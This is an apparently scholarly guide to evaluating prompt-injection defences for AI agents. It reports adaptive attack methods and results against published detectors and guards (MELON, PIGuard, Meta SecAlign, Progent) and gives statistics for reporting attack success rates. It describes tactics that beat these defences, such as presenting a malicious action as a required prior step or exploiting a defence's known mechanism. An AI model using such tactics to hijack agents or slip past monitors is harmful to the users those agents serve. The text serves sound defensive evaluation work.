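Nasr and colleagues describe adaptive attacks as a four-step loop. Suppose an attacker wants an email assistant to send a private file to an outsider, and a detector screens every incoming email.

1. Propose. The attacker writes several candidate emails.
2. Score. The attacker runs each one through the whole system and records how far it got. An email that the detector flags scores lowest. One that passes the detector but has no effect on the assistant scores higher, and one that makes the assistant look for the file scores higher still.
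3. Select. The attacker keeps the emails that got furthest, along with a few that differ from them.
4. Update. The attacker revises these using what the scores revealed, and starts again.

Step 2 matters most because an attacker who learns only whether an email succeeded can't tell one failure from another, and so has little to guide the search. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a second language model read the agent's output and grade each attempt from 1 to 10. But knowing only success or failure can be enough. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks for each agent and defence, uses only that signal and few queries, yet its attacks succeeded more often than fixed ones against many defences.

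Four kinds of attacker can run the loop. Gradient methods use the target model's internals to calculate which words to change, but they are unreliable on text and need a lot of computation. One well-known method, GCG, makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps to produce a suffix of 20 tokens (words or fragments of words). Reinforcement learning trains an attacking language model, adjusting its weights to favour attacks that scored well. Search keeps the attacking model's weights fixed and maintains a pool of past attempts. In Nasr and colleagues' version, the attacking model is given eight of these at a time, with their scores, and writes a new attack. Human attackers read the agent's responses and revise their attacks by hand.

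### Choices to fix before attacking

A tester should set the rules before the test, because each rule affects the result and is tempting to change once the scores are known.

The threat model specifies what the attacker knows. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who have the model's weights, attackers who see its output probabilities, and attackers who see only the final output. Knowing how the defence works is a separate advantage. The defence MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear in both runs. On one model, the search attack beat MELON in 76% of scenarios without knowing about it. When the attacker also had MELON's paper and code, the attack found instructions that took effect only in the first run, and the attack success rate rose to 95%.

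Feedback is whatever the attacker learns after each attempt. When attacking detectors, Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker the detector's confidence score as well as its decision. A deployed product may reveal much less, but if its detector is publicly available, an attacker can run a copy and read the score.

The budget can limit queries, computation or time. The search attack could use up to 800 queries per scenario, though it usually levelled off after 100 to 200.

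The attacker's goal needs a test that a program or a person can apply, and a stricter goal gives a lower ASR. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition in which most scenarios required the agent to carry out a harmful action and also conceal it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts but met the other criteria in only about half of those, so its ASR was 8.5%.

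Results also depend on whether attackers can practise on the same scenarios used to score them. The search attack wrote a separate attack for each scenario and could retry that scenario hundreds of times. CAISI's red-teamers had a harder job in the agent-hijacking test of January 2025 because they had not practised on the office tasks used for scoring, yet they raised the ASR on those tasks from 11% to 81%. The model had resisted earlier attacks much better than its predecessor, so a test using only those attacks would have missed its weakness to new ones.

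Finally, the tester needs a rule for when to stop, such as at the first success, when the budget runs out, or after a long run of attempts without progress. Jain and colleagues stopped after 15 rounds to limit computation. The share of successful attacks was still rising, so it would probably have been higher with more rounds.

### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, using the methods they thought most likely to work against each. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Three of the twelve change the prompt, three train the model on attacks, four are detectors, and two depend on a secret that the attacker supposedly doesn't know.

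The group tested eight of the twelve defences on agents in AgentDojo, using 80 combinations of user task and malicious goal. The table gives results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, except for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a language model trained to resist injections.

| Defence | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, search attack | Median queries to first success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
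| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Meta SecAlign (training) | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON (secret) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

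The medians leave out scenarios in which the search found nothing within 800 queries. The Protect AI rates leave out goals that became impossible because the detector wrongly flagged the target secret as an attack and removed it.

Meta SecAlign shows the largest change among the defences whose developers had used this benchmark's fixed attacks. Its developers reported an ASR of 2%, and Nasr and colleagues measured 5% when they repeated the test, but the search attack reached 96%. The two prompt defences hardly affected the search attack. Many successful attacks presented the malicious action as a step that the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task, and repeating the user's task, as Prompt Sandwiching does, doesn't counter that.

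PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it. This is consistent with the high false-positive rate that Zhuowen Liu measured on the same benchmark. Nasr and colleagues doubt whether the detectors' small signs of robustness would remain if they were tuned to an acceptable false-positive rate.

They tested the other four defences on different benchmarks. A reinforcement learning attack succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO, which optimises a protective prompt against known jailbreaks, and a gradient attack succeeded in 96%. Reinforcement learning also succeeded against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, in every case tested.

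The fourth, Data Sentinel, asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as safe if the key comes back. The attacker's first attempts all failed, and a tester who stopped there would have thought Data Sentinel was robust. The attacker then found a few attempts that partly worked and refined them quickly. It learned to redefine the user's task instead of openly replacing it, and got the model to do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

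Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure, so they warn that these scores are not comparable across defences. PIGuard's 71% and RPO's 98%, for example, come from different benchmarks, with different attackers and goals. Comparisons within the table are safer but still rough, because the search ran only once per scenario and its results varied considerably from run to run. With GPT-5 Mini, the ASR was 75% without a defence and 47% with Spotlighting, but Spotlighting made almost no difference with the other three models in the study. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would also produce a high ASR against GPT-5 Mini.

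The study left out CaMeL and similar designs. In these designs, the planning model never sees the untrusted text, so the attack would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios regardless of its wording. For such systems, Nasr and colleagues recommend choosing scenarios in which the untrusted data influences what the agent does next.

### What human attackers add

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios used to test both the participants and the search attack, the search attack succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively succeeded in 100%.

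That comparison favours the humans, because it counts a scenario as broken if any participant broke it, and up to several hundred people tried each one, while the search had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best broke 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two broke fewer. A team that hires one good red-teamer will probably miss some of what a crowd would find.

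The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, which CAISI also reported on, had 464 participants, who attacked 13 models rather than separate defences. The paper's introduction counts over 240,000 attempts, while the final dataset holds 271,588 after the removal of duplicates, of which 8,648 succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5% of attempts, but participants found at least one working attack on it in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% of attempts succeeded, and participants found a working attack in all 37 scenarios.

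Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to single-turn attacks, because participants saw the whole preceding conversation and knew which action to aim for, information that real attackers rarely have. However, successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts until the end, which suggests that participants had not run out of ideas. The rates also average over novices and experts, and a handful of skilled people accounted for a large share of the successes. An expert with the same information might well succeed more than 0.5% of the time.

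In the competition, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker target, worked on Opus. For testers who have to borrow attacks, a small collection that has beaten strong systems may therefore be more useful than a large one built against weak systems.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) collected 208,095 distinct attacks from 839 participants in another public challenge. To succeed, an email had to appear in the assistant's mailbox search, get past production-level defences, and trigger an unauthorised tool call with the right arguments. When the researchers ran attacks from the collection on other models, the attack success rate was 58% for GPT-4o, 47% for GPT-5 mini and 32% for Meta SecAlign.

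Participants wrote these attacks adaptively, but the collection became a fixed test set once the challenge ended. Meta SecAlign came out later, so none of them had adapted to it. Its 32% is a useful held-out result, from a much harder test than the one on which its developers reported 2%. Someone attacking Meta SecAlign directly would probably succeed more often.

### One round or fifteen

Jain and colleagues examined how much a test misses if each attacker gets only one try. They wrote 21 scenarios, such as a reviewing assistant that must not accept a forged score, and ran 945 contests between pairs of models. The attacking model could make up to 15 attempts and had access to all its earlier ones. The defending model had no memory of earlier attempts, as would be the case if an attacker kept opening new sessions.

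Counting only the first round, the ASR was 0% against Claude Opus 4.6, 0% against GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Over 15 rounds it was 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%. (The abstract that Jain and colleagues published at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, gives somewhat higher figures of 8.3% to 19.0%.)

An attacker with 15 attempts would win more often than an attacker with one, even if it learned nothing between attempts. To separate the effect of learning from the effect of extra attempts, Jain and colleagues repeated three scenarios with an attacker that kept no memory of earlier attempts. It won none of 36 contests, while an attacker with the same 15 attempts and a memory won 13 of 36. At least in those scenarios, the gain came from learning.

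The gap between one round and fifteen may be larger here than elsewhere, because Jain and colleagues revised their scenarios partly so that successful attacks could develop over several rounds. The defending models also had no tools and produced only text, so the results apply only indirectly to agents.

The defender's memory also mattered. In another set of three scenarios, attackers won 31 of 54 contests against defenders that started afresh and 17 of 54 against defenders that remembered the earlier rounds. A tester should choose the setup that matches the product, so if users, and therefore attackers, can open a new session at will, the defender should start afresh in the test too.

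The group also tried a simple defence, a paragraph telling the model to trust its original task over later text that contradicts it. Across six scenarios, the attackers' wins fell from 110 to 70 out of 270. In the scenario with the forged review score, they fell from 13 of 45 to none, but in one where the model had to protect a password, they stayed at 18 of 45. Reporting only the average would have hidden the defence's failure to reduce wins in the password scenario.

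### A defence that held

Progent, a guard that checks each tool call against rules about permitted tools and arguments, did much better in an adaptive test. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested it on AgentDojo with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the agent. The average attack success rate fell from 25.8% without Progent to 4.2% with it. Under an attack designed for Progent, the rate was 2.6%.

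The most promising target in Progent was the language model that writes its rules. The rules are ordinary code, which leaves an attacker less to optimise against, but the model can loosen them as the agent reads new data. The attack therefore described the malicious action as a routine step that somebody had already authorised, so that the model might permit it.

| AgentDojo environment | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
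|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The results for the separate environments are less reassuring than the average. The undefended agent ignored every injection in Workspace, so the results there don't test Progent. In Banking, the adaptive attack did slightly better than the standard one. The rise was 1.8 points, which is larger than either of the reported standard deviations (0.7 and 1.3), though Narisetty and colleagues dismiss it as within one standard deviation. The numbers are too small to establish whether the adaptive attack is more effective.

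In Slack, the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, even though it was designed to be stronger. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the polite wording meant to persuade the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. If so, the 2.6% partly reflects a weak attack. The study did not run the adaptive attack on the agent without Progent, which would have tested this explanation.

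They acknowledge the other limits. The test used one small model, one hand-written attack template and eight user tasks per environment, and nobody tried to optimise the attack using the models' weights. Qwen2.5-7B also wrote Progent's rules, whereas Progent's developers had used GPT-4o. The study has not been peer reviewed, and although it is independent of Progent's developers, the company behind it builds security tools on the same principle. With the protection in place, the share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls.

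Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, call this the only published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor, which overlooks the tests by Progent's developers. They attacked the rule-writing model in several ways and, according to Narisetty and colleagues, measured attack success rates of 0.5% to 4.2%. The two sets of results agree, which is encouraging, but both focus on the same component.

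A stronger test would let the attacker try other methods, such as pursuing the goal using only actions that the rules already allow, persuading the user to approve the action, or finding a route that the guard does not monitor. Toyoda and colleagues list 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect, and five of them bypass every kind of control they considered except one inside the operating system's kernel. Narisetty and colleagues name attacks through permitted actions as their next experiment.

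### Are unlimited attackers realistic?

Developers sometimes object that nobody will spend a fortune on hijacking an email assistant, and that a filter which stops casual attackers is worth having even if experts can beat it. Nasr and colleagues agree that such a filter is worth having, but they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much it costs to break. They argue that a defence which can be broken in a day on a cluster of GPUs should not count as secure in the way that good cryptography is.

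Their own results weaken the objection. When the search beat a defence in the table, it typically needed between 14 and 46 queries. The payment guard's threat model allowed the attacker a thousand emails, enough for all 800 queries. An attacker can also do most of the work on a private copy of the system and send only the finished attack, so limiting login attempts or messages may not help.

Even so, it is legitimate to measure how much harder a defence makes an attack, because enough added difficulty would make some attackers give up. PIGuard raised the median number of queries from 13 to 46 and stopped the search altogether in 29% of scenarios. In one task of the human competition, 11.1% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro with its reasoning mode on succeeded without MELON and 0.4% succeeded with it.

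Success rates per submission should be compared with care, though. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. Adding a detector is unlikely to help attackers, so the difference probably comes from who took part and what they submitted. Participants scored more for shorter attacks, which gave them a reason to keep submitting trimmed versions of an attack that already worked.

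A developer who thinks strong attackers are unrealistic can state the attacker's budget and claim protection only up to that level. Narisetty and colleagues quote such results from Anthropic, which tested Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks against an automated attacker called Shade. The attack success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. The first figure is relevant to a system that gives attackers a single chance, and the last is more relevant to a public service.

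For a filter against casual attacks, an honest claim might be that it stopped 95% of the attacks in a named public collection at an FPR of 1%, and that nobody has tested it against attackers who adapt. The claim should also describe the tasks, because *AutoDojo* found that defences work best when the user's request spells out what the agent should do, and that the ASR rises sharply when the user leaves details to text that an attacker can influence. The same filter may therefore be adequate for "send Anna the March report" but not for "deal with whatever is in my inbox".

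Results for a fixed query budget also go out of date. A better attacking model will find more successful attacks in 800 queries than today's model does, so the claim should name the attacking model and the date.

### Why a failed attack never proves robustness

Testers can run only some of the possible attacks, so the measured ASR is a lower limit on what the best attacker with the same budget could achieve, apart from sampling error. A high ASR therefore shows that the defence is weak, but the best attacker might still succeed every time when the measured ASR is low. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken", and that testers should try as hard as they can to break the defence.

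An attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. The attacking program may contain a bug, the budget may be too small, or the attacking model may refuse to write certain attacks because of its safety training. Nasr and colleagues avoided such refusals in their reinforcement-learning attacks by using a model without safety training.

Sometimes a defence survives because the attacker is not good enough. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents could break image-classifier defences. One agent broke 75% of the defences that a teacher had rewritten as simple exercises, but only 13% of those in researchers' original code. The exercises came from real published defences, so the gap probably reflects messy code more than robustness. Today's agents would very likely break more of the same defences.

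Several checks make a failed attack more informative. Running the same attack on the undefended system shows whether the attack works at all. Plotting successes against the number of queries shows whether successes had levelled off. Adding a second kind of attacker also helps. Jain and colleagues found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct working attacks by combining three attacking models as with the best one alone, although this took three times as many contests.

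Someone should also read a sample of the transcripts, because automatic scoring can overstate or understate an attack's success. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacker could choose the phrase that StruQ was supposed to keep out of the model's answer. The attacker earned high scores by repeating the phrase many times. This exploits language models' tendency to echo repeated text, so the scores are weak evidence about StruQ. The output checks that Jain and colleagues used could miss a secret that the model revealed while refusing to reveal it.

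## Working out what the counts support

Even a careful test covers a limited number of attacks, so the rate it measures can differ from the true rate by chance. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a count. The formulas produce an interval from any pair of numbers, even when that interval is meaningless, so a tester also needs to know the assumptions behind them.

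### Exact intervals and the rule of three

Suppose a tester runs *n* attacks and *x* of them get past the guard. The exact interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, runs from *p*_L to *p*_U. At a true miss rate of *p*_U, a test would produce *x* or fewer misses only 2.5% of the time. At *p*_L, it would produce *x* or more misses only 2.5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{x}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{i=x}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.025.$$

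In the invented example, 10 of the 200 attack calls got through on the first run. The 95% interval for the miss rate is 2.4% to 9.0%, so the interval for the block rate is 91.0% to 97.6%. If testers repeated the procedure many times with fresh samples, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

The calculation is simpler when nothing gets through. A guard with miss rate *p* stops *n* independent attacks with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a one-sided 95% upper bound:

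$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This approximation is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the guard had blocked all 200 calls on its first run, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be 1.49%, and the rule of three gives 1.5%. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is slightly higher, at 1.8%, so a report should state whether its bound is one-sided or two-sided.

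The same rule applies to false alarms. The guard blocked none of 100 harmless calls, so the upper bound on its false positive rate is about 3%. A company whose agents make 10,000 harmless calls a day could still see nearly 300 of them blocked. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 harmless calls without a false alarm.

Many reports use a simpler interval, the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this interval has zero width when a system gets everything right or everything wrong, so a score of 200 out of 200 would wrongly imply that the guard never fails. In their simulations with 100 questions, these nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They find the exact interval wider than necessary and prefer the Wilson interval, an approximation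 that the Python library SciPy also provides. For 190 out of 200, Wilson gives 91.0% to 97.3%, so choosing it over the exact interval hardly matters here. The exact interval's slight caution also seems appropriate for a security claim.

All these methods assume that the attacks are independent draws from a defined population. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes the assumption explicit by treating the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen set. The team wrote 20 templates and made ten variants of each, so its 200 calls are not such a sample.

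### Ten variants of one attack

All ten misses in the first run came from a single template. If the guard always blocks or misses all variants of a template together, the team effectively has 20 observations, and the guard blocked 19 of them. The measured block rate is still 95%, but the exact interval runs from 75.1% to 99.9%. If the guard had blocked everything, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 13.9% instead of 1.5%.

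Most cases lie between full independence and complete dependence. Statisticians describe the dependence with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0 if variants of the same template are no more alike in outcome than other attacks, and 1 if they always have the same outcome. With *m* variants per template, the variance of the score grows by a factor called the design effect, and the effective number of attacks shrinks accordingly:

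$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured ρ on two capability benchmarks. It was about 0.74 for variants of a school maths problem and 0.037 for programming tasks from the same software project. Nobody knows which value is closer for variants of an attack, but the team's templates, with their changed names and amounts, look more like the maths problems. The table applies both values to a perfect first run of 200 calls.

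| Correlation between variants (ρ) | Effective number of attacks | Approximate upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 200 | 1.5% |
| 0.037 (as for the programming tasks) | 150 | 2.0% |
| 0.74 (as for the maths problems) | 26 | 10.8% |
| 1 (stand or fall together) | 20 | 13.9% |

Ignoring the correlation can make a confidence interval much too narrow. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 maths problems and scored the same model on them. When each problem came from a different template, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When each set had ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, and in the second they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

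Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the correlation from the test data. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Clustering raises the standard error for the team's first run from 1.5 to 4.9 points, and the usual calculation then gives a block rate between 85% and 105%. The impossible upper limit suggests that one failing template gives this method too little information. Bowyer and colleagues also found clustered standard errors unreliable in small samples.

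A perfect score is worse still, because with no misses there is no variation from which to estimate ρ. Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results on other questions and widens the interval accordingly, which brought coverage back to 93–98% on the concentrated sets. A team without earlier results can count templates instead of calls and accept the wide interval.

Writing more templates is better than writing more variants of each. If ρ is 0.74, 100 templates with two variants each count as about 115 independent attacks, and a perfect score would put an upper bound of 2.6% on the miss rate. The 20 templates with ten variants each count as only 26. Even 100 templates may all reflect the habits of the person who wrote them, and adjusting for variants does not correct for that.

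### When to leave the interval out

A confidence interval describes the chance variation in a sample, so it is misleading when nobody drew a sample. *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (2026) compares rules for confirming that an automated test has found a real vulnerability. A strict rule confirmed all five cases that the researchers had constructed by hand, one for each type of signal. The exact interval for five out of five is 48% to 100%, but the rule confirmed only 18% of 39 findings from actual tests. It required two signals to agree, and each of these findings produced only one.

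Property tests have a similar problem. Liu's runtime HCP scored 18 out of 18, which the formula would turn into an upper bound of about 15% on the miss rate. But Liu picked each request to break a stated rule, so that bound doesn't apply to any wider set of requests.

Developers also should not report a confidence interval for a score on a set that they have used to repair the defence. The rule of three works because a guard with a high miss rate would probably have let something through. That no longer holds after the repairs, so the 1.5% bound does not apply to the team's published 200 out of 200. Hegelich and colleagues nevertheless give an exact interval of 97.2% to 100% for the 132 out of 132 they obtained after adding five rules.

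Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026), by contrast, write in *PocketAgents* that their counts from repeated runs of one simulated attack describe "run-to-run behavior of this attack, not an attack distribution" and do not support confidence intervals. In their system, language models investigate signs of an intrusion and propose network blocks, and a program checks each proposal before carrying it out. The team ran the attack 18 times, using three models and two kinds of agent. The system contained the attack in 13 runs. In four others the model's report lacked the required format, and in one the model did not confirm an attack.

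Barbieri and colleagues are right to leave out the confidence interval, because the 18 runs do not represent any wider set of attacks or models. The formula would give 46.5% to 90.3%, but GPT-5.2 contained the attack in all six of its runs and GPT-4o-mini in two of six, so a different choice of models would have changed the total. The counts could support an interval for a much narrower quantity, the chance that one model and agent will contain this same attack if someone runs it again. However, each combination had only three runs, and even three successes out of three are compatible with a true rate as low as 37%. Barbieri and colleagues also ran no harmless trials, so they make no claim about false alarms.

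An interval on a self-written set can describe the attacks the same authors would write if they did the work again, provided that the defence was fixed before the test and the authors did not select prompts by their results. *AttackEval* (2026), for example, gives 95% intervals for 250 prompts written for the study, 25 in each category. Readers usually want to know about other people's attacks, and for that purpose such intervals leave out the largest source of error.

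That error can be large even when the sampling error is small. *AutoDojo* reports an ASR of 0.0% for a standard attack on a DeepSeek V4 Pro agent protected by the PIGuard detector, but attacks generated for that system succeeded 8.2% of the time. More runs of the standard attack would have tightened the bound around zero without bringing it closer to 8.2%. Similarly, Ray states that a guard's statistical guarantee requires the violations used to calibrate it to be exchangeable with those that occur in deployment. An attacker who rewrites the text the guard reads breaks this condition.

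Harmless inputs are usually easier to sample than attacks, so an interval is often justified for the FPR even when it isn't for the block rate. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026) describes a program that writes detection rules for security logs. The paper calls its 100% detection rate self-referential, because the test built each attack from a keyword in the rule it was testing. It treats the false-alarm counts as meaningful. There were none in 700 checks on chat prompts and four in 800 on web requests.

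The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.4% for a result of 0 out of 700. However, the 700 checks appear to be seven rules applied to 100 generated prompts each. If every rule received the same prompts, there were only 100 independent inputs, and the upper bound on the share of prompts that trigger any rule is about 3%.

### Repeated attempts

A small miss rate is little comfort if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

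$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If the miss rate is at the 1.5% bound from a perfect first run, an attacker has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 200. The chance is 95% whenever the number of attempts equals the number of attacks in the test, because the bound is the miss rate at which *n* attacks all fail only 5% of the time. A perfect score on *n* attacks therefore cannot rule out a 95% chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in *n* similar attempts.

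The 78% comes from the worst miss rate compatible with the test, so the true figure could be far lower. It also depends on attempts being independent, which real ones are not. An attacker who resends the same call to a fixed program will get the same answer every time, so the chance of success stays at 1.5% after 100 attempts. An attacker who learns from each refusal, as attackers did in Jain and colleagues' contests, may do much better than the formula predicts.

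Systems that use language models lie between these extremes, because the same input can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, measured this by running ordinary customer-service tasks four times each. An agent without a guard completed telecom tasks in 38.4% of trials. If every trial had the same independent chance of success, the agent would have completed all four trials for about 2% of tasks, but it did so for 19.3%, because it could do some tasks reliably and others hardly ever. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) finds the same clustering in attacks on a small open model. It estimates that an attacker who resends one prompt ten times succeeds at least once with probability 93.6%, which is lower than if the ten attempts were independent.

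Two systems with the same average can therefore perform very differently when an attacker repeats an attack. Suppose 1% of attacks always beat one guard and the rest never do, while every attack beats a second guard 1% of the time. Both guards have an ASR of 1% for single attempts. If an attacker picks one attack and sends it 100 times, the ASR is still 1% against the first guard but 63% against the second.

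Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, saw this effect in Llama 2 when they varied the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. The share of harmful requests that succeeded on a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (the most random settings). The share that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with randomness, because requests that had almost never worked now worked occasionally.

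A tester should therefore measure the success rate over *k* attempts directly instead of calculating it from the single-attempt rate, and should give it a cautious interval. In Qiu's maths experiments, the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 16 attempts was harder to estimate than its single-attempt score. Even after Qiu widened the intervals to allow for shared templates, they contained the true share only 76% of the time on sets made from ten templates.

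### Random runs and unreliable judges

Running every attack several times reduces the part of the error that comes from the model's randomness, but not the part that comes from the choice of attacks. With *n* independent attacks and *K* runs of each, Miller's formula for the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{attacks}} + \frac{V_{\text{runs}}}{K}\right),$$

where *V*_attacks measures how much the success probability differs between attacks, and *V*_runs how much the outcome of a single attack varies from run to run. If the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two runs reduce the variance by a third and four runs by half. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. Running 200 attacks five times each therefore does not give a sample of 1,000, and a tester should average the runs of each attack before calculating an interval. Miller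 also advises against lowering the model's temperature just to make results steadier, since this changes the system under test.

The count may also be wrong because something has to decide whether each attack succeeded. A program can check whether a payment went through, but testers often use a language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Suppose this judge recognises a share *t* of the real successes and wrongly reports success for a share *f* of the failures. If the true ASR is α, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured ASR is

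$$t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha).$$

Small judging errors matter most when successes are rare. If the true ASR is 1.5%, a judge that recognises 90% of successes and mislabels 5% of failures as successes would produce a measured ASR of about 6.3%, and nearly four in five of the reported successes would be false. A larger test would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct this bias.

The usual remedy is for people to label a sample of the outputs, estimate *t* and *f* from it, and solve the equation for α. They need to do this separately for each system. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true ASR of 50%, with a judge that is right about 80% of the outputs of each. The measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems. In practice, other researchers found that their judges often mistook one of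 Claude 2.1's safe responses for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. Judges may also err more on attacks that contain strings of nonsense, because these can produce garbled answers that look like successes.

### Comparing two attack success rates

Two measured rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2, which reported attack success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method generated 392 responses to each harmful request, used a scoring model to pick the best one, and counted a success if that response was harmful. The second generated one response per request. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the difference between 89% and 31% may have little to do with the methods.

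They also tested how often repeating a request works without a jailbreak. They sent 160 harmful requests to Llama 2 and sampled 50 responses to each. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful. In an earlier study that allowed about 50 attempts, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model, and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a new attack that needs 50 attempts should at least do better than repeating the plain request 50 times.

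Jailbreak rates can also have different denominators. Most published rates are the share of goals achieved, while others are the share of attempts that succeeded. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 35% of scenarios but 0.5% of attempts, so comparing one model's per-scenario rate with a rival's per-attempt rate would be badly misleading.

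The requests may not be equally harmful, or harmful at all. One of the 160 requests was for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy. They judged that answering would clearly violate the policy in one case, might violate it in seven and would not violate it in two. The earlier study had reported an ASR above 80% in that category and presented it as a failure of OpenAI's safeguards.

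Once the goals, attempt limits and judges match, the most informative comparison is between two defences on the same attacks. Miller recommends analysing the difference on each item, because an attack that is hard for one defence tends to be hard for the other. Suppose one guard blocks 190 of 200 independent attacks and a second blocks 180. If the second guard misses the same ten attacks as the first and ten more, all ten disagreements favour the first guard. Two equally good guards would produce a split at least that uneven only 0.2% of the time. If the two guards miss entirely different attacks, the disagreements split 20 to 10 in favour of the first, and equally good guards would produce a split at least that uneven about 10% of the time. The totals are the same in both cases, so readers need the results for each attack to tell them apart.

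Small tests often produce differences of only a few cases. Kang and colleagues report that their guard had an ASR of 8.7% against persuasive users, compared with 12.5% for a rival guard and 20% for an unguarded agent. Each rate comes from 20 attack tasks with four trials each, so the two guards differ by three trials out of 80. Even if all 80 trials were independent, the exact interval for the better guard would be 3.6% to 17.2%, which includes the rival's 12.5%. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports an ASR of 20% with the defence MELON and 17.5% with no defence. Every rate in that experiment is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases, so the apparent harm from MELON may be a difference of one attack.

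## Reporting a score on a benchmark the authors wrote themselves

A self-written test and the guard it evaluates share their authors' blind spots. The authors also decide what counts as a successful attack, so even an honest, correctly calculated rate depends on that decision. Two defensible rules can give very different results, as Leong's two ways of counting deletions did.

Authors usually choose the rival systems too, and they know how to tune their own defence better than anyone else's. They also decide when to stop testing, and they tend to publish a pleasing score but look for faults in the test after a disappointing one. Suppose a guard blocks 90% of the kind of attack that its team writes. On a new set of 100 independent attacks of that kind, it has about a 6% chance of scoring 95% or more. If the team writes five such sets, each time trying to improve the test, the guard has about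 a 26% chance of scoring that high on at least one. Publishing only that score would mislead readers, even though the team counted correctly.

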